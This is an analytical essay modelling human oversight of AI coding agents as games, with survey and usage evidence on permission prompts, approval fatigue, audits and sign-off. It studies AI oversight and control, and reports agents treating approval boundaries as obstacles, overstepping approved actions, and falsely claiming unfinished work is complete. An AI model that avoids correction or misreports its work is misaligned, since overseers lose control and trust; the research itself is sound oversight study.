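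Small errors in modelling what the players know can also matter. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) describes two players who share a payoff and each choose one of two actions. There are two equally likely states. In one, the players get 1 if their actions match, and in the other they get 1 if their actions differ. Neither knows the state, so every pair of plans averages 1/2 and is an equilibrium. Morris and Ui then add a third, very unlikely state and give the players private signals. Each signal alone reveals almost nothing about whether to match, but the signals are related so that, in the only equilibrium, the players almost always match or differ as the state requires. Their average payoff is close to 1, and no equilibrium of the original game resembles this behaviour.

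A designer who correctly estimates what the human and the AI each believe could therefore still mispredict what they will do together. Morris and Ui prove that a unique best equilibrium survives such errors if each player's higher action makes the other's more worthwhile in every state. Tong's game doesn't meet this condition when the operator's only correction is to stop the retrieval. Asking makes intervention more worthwhile when the shelf is failing, but it lets the operator stop a useful job when the shelf is sound.

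## Inferring payoffs from what overseers and AI systems do

Every game so far has had known payoffs. A real coding agent and its user leave only a log of requests, clicks and commands, so measuring how close their interaction is to a potential game requires inferring their payoffs from their choices. Those choices reveal only part of the information the earlier tests need.

### What would have to be measured

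Where an interaction lies between the asking game and the inspection game depends partly on whether the human can stop an action that the AI didn't ask about, which can be checked in the permission settings. The rest depends on how each player responds to the other, which can be inferred from their choices. The earlier test for a weighted potential requires only these responses.

Observed choices don't determine the harmonic share, because it depends on the units of each player's payoffs. Rescaling the AI's payoffs can move the share anywhere from 0 to almost 37% in the coding example, and between about 37% and 85% in the inspection game. As the AI's payoffs shrink towards zero, the shares in the two games approach the same value, because the human's gains are 8 and 2 in both.

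Choices in the asking game can't settle the ask-burden assumption either, because users with very different burdens q leave the same log.

Logs also omit some of the human's choices. In the game Tong studied, the human's choice becomes public only when the AI asks. Similarly, a permission log doesn't record whether the user was paying attention when the agent acted without asking. If a human and an AI have settled at play/trust, we learn only that neither a nor c is negative. No correction happens, so b_A and b_H could be anything. We learn more if they have settled at ask/oversee, because b_A must then be at least a, and b_H at least c.

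### Testing for a potential without estimating payoffs

Economists can test whether someone's purchases are consistent with maximising a utility function without assuming the function's form. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem reduces the question to a set of inequalities that compare the cost of each bundle of goods with the cost of the bundle the buyer chose. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) shows that only the signs of these cost differences matter.

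Deb (2009), in *A testable model of consumption with externalities*, extended this approach to buyers whose purchases affect one another. Each observation t records the prices p_t and what each person i bought, x_t^i. The purchases are consistent with equilibrium in a game with a concave potential if and only if there are numbers V_t and positive numbers λ_t^i such that, for every pair of observations t and t′,

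V_t′ ≤ V_t + Σ_i λ_t^i × p_t · (x_t′^i − x_t^i).

Here V_t is the value of the potential at observation t, and λ_t^i is how much the potential would rise if person i had slightly more to spend. The unknowns enter linearly, so a computer can quickly check whether a solution exists.

Suppose that at April's prices, everyone's March purchases would have cost less than what they bought in April. By the inequality, the potential must then be lower in March than in April. If everyone's April purchases would also have cost less at March's prices than what they bought in March, the potential must be lower in April than in March. Both can't be true, so no concave potential fits these purchases.

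To apply the test to oversight, a researcher could treat reviewers' hours as budgets and the minutes each kind of review takes as prices. But passing would reveal little about payoffs. Deb proves that any data that pass could have come from players who all have the same payoff, so the test can't distinguish an ordinal potential from an exact one or measure a cycle sum. Failing wouldn't rule out a potential either, because the test requires the potential to be concave. Deb shows that without this requirement, potential games place hardly any restriction on the data. The asking game's potential, for example, isn't concave when there are two stable outcomes, so the game could fail the test.

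The test can be easy to pass, as an application to electricity use shows. *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks* (2015) examined ten zones of Ontario's power grid over 79 days. Four zones individually failed the test for utility maximisation, even with an allowance for noise, yet the ten together were consistent with a concave potential game. In a separate simulation with 20 observations, about 30% of datasets from players who chose at random passed a noise-tolerant version of the test, even after the researchers adjusted the prices to make it more discriminating.

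*A revealed preference theory of monotone choice and strategic complementarity* (Lazzati, Quah and Shirai, 2017) may offer a more suitable test for oversight. It tests whether a higher action by one player makes a higher action by another more attractive. This is true of the asking game when both players welcome corrections, but not of the inspection game. Some versions of the test use data from many different groups, so a researcher wouldn't need a long record of one pair.

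### Estimating payoffs under noisy choice

To estimate the size of payoffs, researchers usually assume quantal response, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. The logit rule described earlier is the most common version. Let s be the probability that the AI asks and r the probability that the human oversees. In equilibrium,

ln(s/(1 − s)) = (r × b_A − a)/τ_A

ln(r/(1 − r)) = (s × b_H − c)/τ_H,

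where τ_A and τ_H measure how noisy each player is. Each left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of asking or overseeing. Doubling a player's payoffs and τ together changes nothing, so the frequencies determine only ratios such as b_A/τ_A.

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that quantal response can fit any behaviour in any single game if researchers may choose a different noise distribution for each action. With that freedom, a good fit in one game is no evidence for the payoffs.

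Comparing behavior across several games makes quantal response falsifiable. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016) assume only that the noise stays the same when payoffs change. With two actions, their test only checks that a player never chooses an action less often when its advantage grows. In experiments with variants of matching pennies, they rejected quantal response for the pooled data, but for more than half of the individual players they couldn't reject it. Pooling many users' logs could likewise hide individual users whose behavior is consistent with quantal response.

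*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) measured how well such methods recover known payoffs, using data from 108 sessions in which people played two-by-two games for 200 rounds. Noti hid one of the eight payoffs at a time and estimated it from the other seven and the players' choices. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 22. The root-mean-square error was 3.41 when the method assumed a Nash equilibrium, 2.82 when it assumed logit responses, and 2.32 for the best method, which assumes that players tend to choose actions with low regret. In the coding example, an error of 2.32 in b_A or b_H would be more than half the cycle sum. Estimating a real user's payoffs would also be harder than in this test, because we wouldn't start out knowing seven of them.

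### An example with two cost levels

Suppose a researcher observes the coding agent and its user in quiet weeks, when overseeing lowers the user's payoff by c = 2, and in busy weeks, when c = 8. The frequencies below solve the two logit equations with a = 1, b_A = 6, b_H = 10 and τ = 10/3 for both players. The researcher knows a and both values of c, and has to infer the other parameters.

| | c = 2 | c = 8 |
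|---|---|---|
| AI asks (s) | 77.3% | 57.7% |
| Human oversees (r) | 84.8% | 33.9% |

The cost c isn't part of the AI's payoff, so if the AI asks less in busy weeks, the only possible reason in the model is that the human oversees less. This means b_A is positive, whatever form the noise takes. The AI's log-odds of asking fall by 0.92 while r falls by 0.51, so b_A/τ_A is about 1.8. Substituting this into the AI's equation gives a/τ_A = 0.3, so b_A is six times a.

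The sign of b_H is harder to establish. The human oversees less in busy weeks both because overseeing costs more and because fewer requests arrive, and the frequencies alone can't separate these effects. But the logit rule implies that anyone who oversees more than half the time gains by it on average, so b_H must be positive to outweigh c. Its size comes from solving

1.72 = (0.773 × b_H − 2)/τ_H

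−0.67 = (0.577 × b_H − 8)/τ_H,

which gives b_H = 10 and τ_H = 3.3. To find the sign of b_H without relying on the logit rule, a designer could change a instead of c, since that changes how many requests arrive without changing the human's payoffs directly.

Suppose these frequencies come from 1,000 independent rounds at each cost level, and the human's choice is visible only when the AI asks. The standard errors below use the usual linear approximation.

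| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| b_A/τ_A | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| b_A, with a = 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| b_H | 10 | 0.4 |
| D = b_H − b_A | 4 | 2.3 |

The sign of b_A is clear, and would be fairly clear even with 100 rounds at each cost level. Its size is much less certain because the estimate is a multiple of a, which is small compared with the noise. The 95% interval for the cycle sum runs from about −0.6 to 8.6, so 2,000 rounds aren't enough to rule out an exact potential. The true interval is somewhat lopsided because the estimate of b_A divides by a small, uncertain number. Estimating D to within 1 would take about 21,000 rounds at each cost level, and D would still depend on the units chosen for each player's payoffs.

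### How the inference can fail

The example relies on an exclusion restriction, meaning that some variable affects one player's payoff but not the other's. *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information* (Bajari, Hong and Ryan, 2010) uses such restrictions to identify payoffs in games like these. The restriction fails if the agent can tell that its user is busy and has been trained to interrupt busy people less. Then *a* rises with *c*, and the researcher mistakes the agent's reluctance to interrupt a busy user for a response to oversight.

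The method also assumes that each player knows how often the other acts. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes research that found Burger King had biased beliefs, and that assuming correct beliefs made the estimated effects of competition much too small. Similarly, if the agent noticed only half of the fall in oversight, the estimate of b_A/τ_A would be half its true value.

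Multiple equilibria cause a different problem. If a pair moves from ask/oversee to play/trust, their payoffs may not have changed at all. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that when a model allows several equilibria and doesn't determine which one occurs, the data may fit a range of payoffs instead of a single value. (The noise in the worked example is high enough to leave only one equilibrium.)

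Inverse game theory goes further and looks for all the payoffs that could explain the observed play. The set of such payoffs is always large. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that payoffs of zero everywhere are compatible with any equilibrium, because nobody can gain by switching. They also show that rare actions make the set very hard to estimate. In the asking game, an AI that never asks must have r × b_A no greater than a. If it asks even once in a million rounds and is playing an exact equilibrium, the two must be equal. These cases allow very different payoffs, but observers can hardly tell them apart. Even if an AI asked once in 1,000 rounds, observers would have to watch about 3,000 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing it ask. Barbara and colleagues avoid the sudden change in possible payoffs by allowing approximate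 equilibria, although the number of observations needed still grows as the approximation gets tighter.

Stronger assumptions shrink the set of possible payoffs, but they can also determine the answer in advance. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) recovers payoffs by solving linear equations in the logarithms of choice ratios, provided the observed play is varied enough to give a unique solution. It assumes that the game is zero-sum, which may suit competitors but would rule out a user and an agent both welcoming a correction.

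### Measuring time and money directly

Some payoffs are easier to measure than to infer. A stopwatch gives the time a review takes, which is most of c, and the cost of restoring deleted files gives part of b_H. A request that takes 30 seconds costs a user whose time is worth $60 an hour about 50 cents. The true q is probably higher, because returning to interrupted work also takes effort.

A researcher can estimate q better by giving the user a choice that the asking game leaves out. Suppose the user can pay to remove requests about actions already known to be harmless. The user loses no corrections by removing them, so the most they would pay per request is an estimate of q. The burden is nonstrategic in the original game, but it affects this new choice.

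These methods measure the human's payoffs in money, so comparing them with the AI's payoffs requires an exchange rate between money and reward. If q is 50 cents and the agent loses one point of reward by asking, q is at least as large as a only if a point is worth 50 cents or less.

### Whether an AI system has payoffs

Economists can define payoffs as numbers that summarise consistent choices. On this behavioural reading, an AI system has payoffs if its choices are consistent enough, whether or not it wants anything.

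Recent experiments disagree about whether language models' choices are consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different groups of people, and fitted a utility to each outcome. These utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that were not used in the fitting. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. Preferences are transitive if a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the models' transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1.

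But adding an obviously worse third investment often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. On a scale where 1 means no such effect, scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92.

Moral choices looked much less orderly in Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), *Do large language models rank moral values?* Five models each judged which of two moral violations was worse in 12 sets of comparisons. The choices fitted a single ranking, even loosely, in only 36 of the 60 sets, and the model followed that ranking at least 90% of the time in only 8. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a coherent ranking. But for the three models they examined most closely on this point, the averaged ranking matched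 none of the rankings in the individual sets.

This finding weakens the evidence that preferences were coherent in the investment experiment, because Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders of presentation before testing transitivity. The investments also had numerical returns and risks, which may make them easier to rank than moral violations. In both experiments, the researchers mostly inferred a model's preference from its first word or symbol, whereas a coding agent may reason at length before deciding whether to ask.

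Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and draw on a different one each time. Across seven models and four tasks, they found cycles in the models' choices that no single ranking with random noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options were fixed. Mixtures of rankings often predicted choices better than a single ranking. On moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But the number was also nearly five for one model comparing the populations of US cities, a task with right answers, so some of the variety may reflect gaps in knowledge rather than competing values.

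With only two actions, ask and play, an AI's preferences can't form a cycle of this kind, but a mixture of preferences could still mislead an observer. Suppose an agent with a = 1 and τ = 10/3 acts half the time as if b_A were 6 and half the time as if it were −6. As oversight rises from never to always, the agent's rate of asking rises from 43% to 82% in the first mode and falls from 43% to 11% in the second. The combined rate only rises from 43% to 46%. Judging from a log, the agent would appear to hardly care about correction, even though it sometimes plays the asking game in which both players welcome correction and sometimes the one in which the AI avoids it.

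The preferences a model reports in a questionnaire may also have little effect on what it does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman told models that if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly in 51.2% of decided comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time. An agent that says it welcomes correction may therefore not ask for it more often, so an estimate of b_A should come from its decisions to ask or play. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly recommends using consistency tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function of the kind economists use to measure welfare.

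The other reading takes the AI's payoffs from its training reward. A developer who wrote the reward knows a and b_A without estimating them, and training can instil a chosen preference quite precisely. Buchanan and Foster trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards two levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new choices. (They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors, both are outside.) The task was narrow and the target explicit, so the result doesn't show that a complicated reward would carry over as faithfully to every situation an agent meets.

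If the AI's payoff is taken to be its training reward, closeness to a potential game describes the incentives in training and helps predict where further training would lead. Overman and Bayati's protection theorem compares the size of the AI's gain with the human's, so it needs this interpretation or some other choice of units. If payoffs are instead inferred from behaviour, closeness describes how a particular agent responds to a particular user, and supports at most a weighted or ordinal potential.

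The two readings can give different results for the same agent. Suppose training used a = 1 and b_A = 6, but the finished agent can't tell how often its user reads requests and asks 60% of the time regardless. Going by the agent's reward, the game has a weighted potential. Going by its behaviour, b_A is zero while b_H is still 10, so the game has no weighted potential, though it has an ordinal one because the agent's preferred action never changes. If the user starts reading every request, the agent will still ask 60% of the time, although its reward implies that it should ask more often.

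## What studies show about the payoffs in real oversight

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how close any real human-AI oversight comes to a potential game. Overman and Bayati built formal models, as did Tong. In Overman and Bayati's experiment, language models played the overseer and learned from payoffs the researchers had written. Neither paper gives a cycle sum or a harmonic share for a working agent and its user.

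There is little research on human overseers. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that empirical work mostly consists of short laboratory studies of human-AI interaction in general, though it cites a year-long study of AI in radiation oncology. The best indirect evidence is about coding agents and comes from company usage figures and surveys of developers. Most of it bears on one or two of the asking game's quantities: the agent's cost of asking (a), the human's burden of being asked (q) and cost of overseeing (c), what each gains from a correction (b_A and b_H), and the probability that the human oversees (r).

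### How often people read what they approve

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. We can infer little about r from this figure alone. The approval rate would be 97% if users read every prompt and 3% deserved rejection, but also if they read one prompt in ten, approved the rest unread, and 30% deserved rejection.

Measuring whether people catch bad requests requires knowing which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

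This test measured how often a bad request leads to a correction, and the agent's incentive to ask depends on that rate. Asking is worthwhile for the agent only if b_A is larger than a divided by the rate. At 17%, a correction has to be worth about six times what the agent loses by asking, and at 5%, twenty times. In the running coding example, b_A is six times a, so the agent would slightly prefer to ask at the start of a session and clearly prefer not to by the end.

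The study's 13.6% is a rough estimate of r in one setting, and r is probably higher in ordinary use, where people have something to lose. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a deleted file would have been no loss to them. If users in general read as rarely as the testers did, and rejected only what they had read, a 3% rejection rate would mean that a careful reader would reject about 22% of all prompts, which is a lot given that Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret, because people who click quickly get to their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also published these results to justify replacing manual approval as the default.

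People report more careful review when surveyed. Among the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September and found that 64% often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or connected tools. These answers confirm that r is well below 1 and changes with the request, but they aren't enough to estimate its size.

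Developers who review code carefully don't seem much less likely to approve an agent's actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes often approve at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Users also can't always correct a request they have read, though the asking game assumes they can. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of these, users had allowed actions automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't tell users what they needed to know, so even an attentive user would have approved some of the requests. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code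 the script contains.

*Let the Agent Do It?* also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When the agent overstepped, a human had usually given explicit approval at the time. Rules that the participants wrote in advance blocked fewer of these actions than case-by-case human approval or review by a model.

### What reading costs and what it saves

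Whether this means users are careless depends on c and b_H. Suppose, for illustration, that reading a request takes ten seconds and that one request in 1,000 would do damage. A user who reads everything spends 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, for each harmful action caught. If the typical harmful action takes an hour to undo, reading every request takes more time than it saves, and the user is right not to do it.

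Most agent actions are probably easy to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions taken through the company's public API. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though Claude could see only part of each customer's system. But the losses can be severe. Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which a human had approved the actions, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Flagged sessions aren't typical, so this is evidence that b_H is occasionally very large, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

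Users push back when they think it matters. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. This determines the sign of b_H for plans, since users wouldn't reject so many if correcting them brought no benefit. If every rejection were worth the same, reading a plan would be worth 13 times as much as reading a permission request, although a plan also takes longer to read.

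The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey made a similar distinction when asked where they want an agent to stop and check with them. About 65% wanted it to do so before touching code that is in live use, critical or important for security, and 57% when its instructions were unclear. So by their own account, b_H exceeds q + c at these points. They mostly wanted check-ins where they had seen agents go wrong. Among developers who had intervened because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it went over expectations, compared with 20% of the others.

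If b_H drives attention, people should read more when more is at stake. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully, and 70.1% said they oversee important or risky work more closely. But Wu and colleagues found that the 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. And 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

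I don't think this shows that danger makes people careless. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and click through more prompts, although the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample is also self-selected, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausibly fast answers. Still, a designer can't assume that a person with more to lose will have a higher r.

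Most of the evidence on the size of c is about time. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which programmers using Copilot, an AI coding assistant, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. Copilot suggested code but didn't run commands, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much time supervising an agent takes. Half of Wu and colleagues' own respondents both agreed that agents had reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

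A tight deadline also raises the cost c. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* described having three hours to deliver something and deciding "I'm not going to read anything". The deadline didn't change the code, so c rose while b_H stayed the same. An employer who judges developers by how much they ship also raises c, because time spent reading reduces how much they can ship.

Fatigue is harder to fit into the model. In the asking game, more requests make overseeing more worthwhile because there is more to correct. In Anthropic's test, however, testers who had already seen many prompts caught fewer dangerous commands. If tiredness explains this, c grows with the number of requests, and reading can be worthwhile at the first prompt but not at the fiftieth, even if the agent would still benefit from correction. When the human incurs c only after a request, as in the version Tong studied,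 the game then has no ordinal potential, so the same two players could start a session in a potential game and leave it as requests accumulate.

### What people give up to avoid being asked

Users' settings can reveal q, unlike a log of approvals, because the settings show what people will give up to stop the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Nearly half of users of the command-line version have written their own rules for allowing shell commands, and most of those rules are broad enough to let almost anything run.

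In the asking game, if requests keep arriving, the human gets −q by ignoring them and b_H − q − c by reading them. Turning them off gives 0. The large share of users who turn them off must therefore think that q is positive and larger than b_H − c. This lower limit on q depends on what users believe a correction is worth, though, and they may be wrong about that.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the same behaviour among users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Some switch to full access to avoid approval prompts, and a sizable minority of users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with the word "python". In the article's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. At ten seconds each, reading them would take two hours, not counting the time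 needed to get back to other work.

The burden may be larger, judging by a figure from Anthropic. Teams and businesses that adopted automatic checking submitted about 25% more code changes for review. If removing the prompts caused the whole increase, the prompts had been reducing these developers' output by a fifth. But the teams were not randomly assigned, and the keenest users of agents probably switched first.

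The burden also differs a lot from person to person. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they give agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing, documentation and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. A designer who sets the agent's a to match the average user's q will therefore choose the wrong a for many users.

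As Claude Code users gain experience, they move from the asking game towards the inspection game, because they approve fewer requests by hand and more often stop an agent that hasn't asked. According to Anthropic, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by the time they have used it 750 times. Over a similar span, the share of turns in which they interrupt it rises from 5% to about 9%. About a third of interruptions supply missing context or a correction, so if that share holds for experienced users, they do this in only about 3% of their turns.

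### What the agent gains or loses by asking

No company has published the numerical rewards or penalties its training gives for asking a question or accepting a correction, so the evidence can at best show whether a and b_A are positive or negative.

Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI optimises its main agent to complete the user's task, and that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. If so, the agent loses by asking, because asking delays the task, and loses more if it is refused, because it may then be unable to finish. Then a would be positive and b_A negative, as in the earlier case where correction usually meant shutdown. The claim about pressure is the developers' own reasoning about their system, and they don't report measuring how strong the pressure is.

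Training can also lower *a*, even below zero, by rewarding an agent for asking. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

The reasons Claude stops suggest that b_A, the agent's payoff from being answered, does not always have the same sign. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns by why it had stopped. In 35% it stopped so the user could choose between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague request, and in 12% to get a password or some other form of access. An answer to any of these helps the agent finish, so even an agent trained purely on completed tasks should benefit from it. Only 11% were requests for approval or confirmation, where the answer may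 be no. b_A could easily be positive for the first three kinds of stop and negative for requests for approval or confirmation.

Claude asks more questions and people interrupt it more on complex tasks, but this doesn't show whether more oversight makes Claude ask more. Complexity gives the agent more to ask about and the human more to correct, so both would increase even if neither player responded to the other. Finding the sign would require varying oversight while holding the task fixed.

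Knowing only the signs of q and a is enough in one case. When both players value a correction equally, the ask-burden assumption holds if q is at least as large as a, and checking this normally requires an exchange rate. But if training makes asking worth something to the agent, a is negative. Many users have shown that q is positive, so the condition then holds at any exchange rate. Rewarding an agent for asking therefore secures this part of the protection without measuring q. However, on requests where the agent still loses from being corrected, the bonus produces the cycle described earlier.

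### What people do in inspection games

Laboratory evidence on the inspection game is better, because the experimenters set the payoffs. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play for money at the University of Leipzig. Half could steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each of the others watched one potential thief and could spend 5 points to inspect, receiving 10 if the inspection uncovered a theft. A thief who was caught lost either 6 or 25 points, depending on the condition. Everyone played 15 rounds under each penalty, and half of the groups started with the low one.

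In the mixed equilibrium, theft should happen 50% of the time under both penalties, while inspections should fall from 83% to 20% as the penalty rises. (The victim's loss of 10 is nonstrategic, so it has no effect on either rate.)

In the experiment, the higher penalty reduced inspections, but by less than the theory predicts. It also reduced theft, which the theory rules out. With the low penalty, people inspected less than 83% of the time and stole more than half the time. With the high penalty, they inspected more than 20% of the time and stole less than half the time.

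Actual behaviour lay between the equilibrium and what would be expected if each player assumed the other chose at random. Under that assumption, stealing would gain 2 points on average with the low penalty and lose 7.5 with the high one, while inspecting would break even with both. Theft rates shifted in the direction of the thief's own payoffs, and inspection rates stayed closer to 50% than at equilibrium.

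Removing the harmonic part of the game leaves those same averages as each player's preferences. By the earlier formula, the harmonic share is 84% with the low penalty and 64% with the high one. Unlike in most cases, the units aren't arbitrary, because both players' payoffs are in money. Although the game's incentives are mostly circular, its potential part correctly predicted whether theft would be above or below its equilibrium level.

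*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports the same two effects and adds that people learn only slowly in these situations. It also had 196 subjects, so it probably describes the same data and shouldn't count as a replication. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) gives the counterpart to the prediction about penalties, which is that paying inspectors more changes only the behaviour of the people they inspect. With the Leipzig payoffs, doubling the reward for a successful inspection should halve the theft rate to 25% without changing the inspection rate.

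The useful result for AI oversight is that harsher penalties may work better than the equilibrium suggests, at least on people. The inspectors resemble human reviewers reasonably well, though reviewers of AI work rarely get a bonus for each fault they find. The thieves are a poor stand-in for a language model, because a trained model doesn't learn within 30 rounds that its user has stopped checking unless something in its input shows this.

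### Permission prompts, sampled audits and sign-off

The evidence establishes the signs of enough payoffs to estimate roughly how close three common oversight practices are to a potential game, but it doesn't establish the payoffs' sizes. The harmonic shares in the last column below are therefore based on made-up payoffs, which are explained after the table.

| Practice | What the evidence supports | What remains unknown | Harmonic share (illustration) |
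|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts: clarifying questions | q and b_H positive, b_A probably positive | Size of b_A, sign of a | 1% |
| Permission prompts: routine approvals | q positive, b_H often below c | Sign of b_A | 9% |
| Sampled audits | Undetected faults harm the human | Whether the AI gains from them | 83% |
| Sign-off by a liable official | Reading takes time | How much blame follows an error | 0% |

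Tong's rule for c suits permission prompts. For a clarifying question, the payoffs in the running coding example give gains of −1, 8, −5 and 0 around the four cells, and the harmonic share is about 1%. Both players benefit when the agent asks and the human answers.

Routine approvals are quite different. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and stopping it is worth 500 to the user and −200 to the agent. Averaged over all requests, b_H is 0.5 and b_A is −0.2. With a still at 1 and c at 2, the gains are −1, −1.5, 1.2 and 0, which gives a harmonic share of 9%. This game even has a weighted potential, because b_A and b_H − c are both negative. The agent would rather not be corrected and the user would rather not read, so both prefer to do without oversight. Profitable moves lead away from asking and reading, and the one harmful request in 1,000 goes through.

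With these numbers, the user is right to let the agent proceed, because reading would use up four times what it saves. The conclusion changes if someone else bears most of the loss, such as the customers whose data the agent deletes, because their losses aren't part of b_H. In the survey of 448 Microsoft developers that Wu and colleagues cite, developers said they would accept less AI autonomy in work where they were responsible for the outcome. This suggests that accountability raises b_H as the overseer sees it, though the survey didn't observe what developers actually did.

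Sampled audits are the least common of these practices in software. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey log or audit agent actions. Audits could catch real problems, since 41% of the developers often see agents claim that work is complete when parts are missing or broken. Whether this is an inspection game depends on whether the agent gains from false claims. Training that rewards finished tasks could create that gain if the grader overlooks the missing parts, and the earlier inspection payoffs, with their harmonic share of 83%, would then be a fair illustration. If the false claims are honest mistakes, the agent has no incentive that inspection must counter, and the human only has to decide how many reports are worth checking.

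The circular incentives also operate slowly here. A deployed model's behaviour mostly changes when its developer trains a new version, so a reviewer who checks less this month won't usually face more false reports next month. The cycle can still occur if the developer uses audit results in the next round of training. An organisation can break it by committing to a sampling rate in advance, as in the earlier inspection game.

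A hypothetical example of the third practice is an official who must sign every benefit refusal that an AI system recommends. The system always submits its recommendation, so only the official has a choice, which is whether to read the file or sign it unread. When only one player in a game has a choice, that player's payoff is an exact potential, so the harmonic share is zero.

The law can require that such a person have real power. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be able to override the output and stop the system, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements determine which actions the overseer can take, but not c or b_H, which depend on the overseer's caseload and on what happens after a mistake.

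Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of the recommendations are wrong, that reading a file takes ten minutes and always reveals the error, and that being blamed for a wrongful refusal is as bad for the official as losing 40 hours of work. If every error led to blame, reading would save the official the equivalent of 48 minutes per file on average, more than the ten minutes it takes. If only one error in twenty led to blame, reading would save 2.4 minutes, and the official would do better to sign without reading. Reading becomes worthwhile for the official when the chance of being blamed for an error exceeds about 21%. A rule that excuses officials who followed the system but punishes those who wrongly overrode it would lower b_H further, possibly below zero.

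This calculation leaves out the applicant's loss. If a wrongful refusal harms an applicant as much as losing 5,000 minutes, reading each file would prevent an average of 100 minutes of harm, ten times as long as the reading takes, but the official would still sign without reading. The protection in Overman and Bayati's theorem applies to the human who plays the game, which here is the official rather than the applicant.
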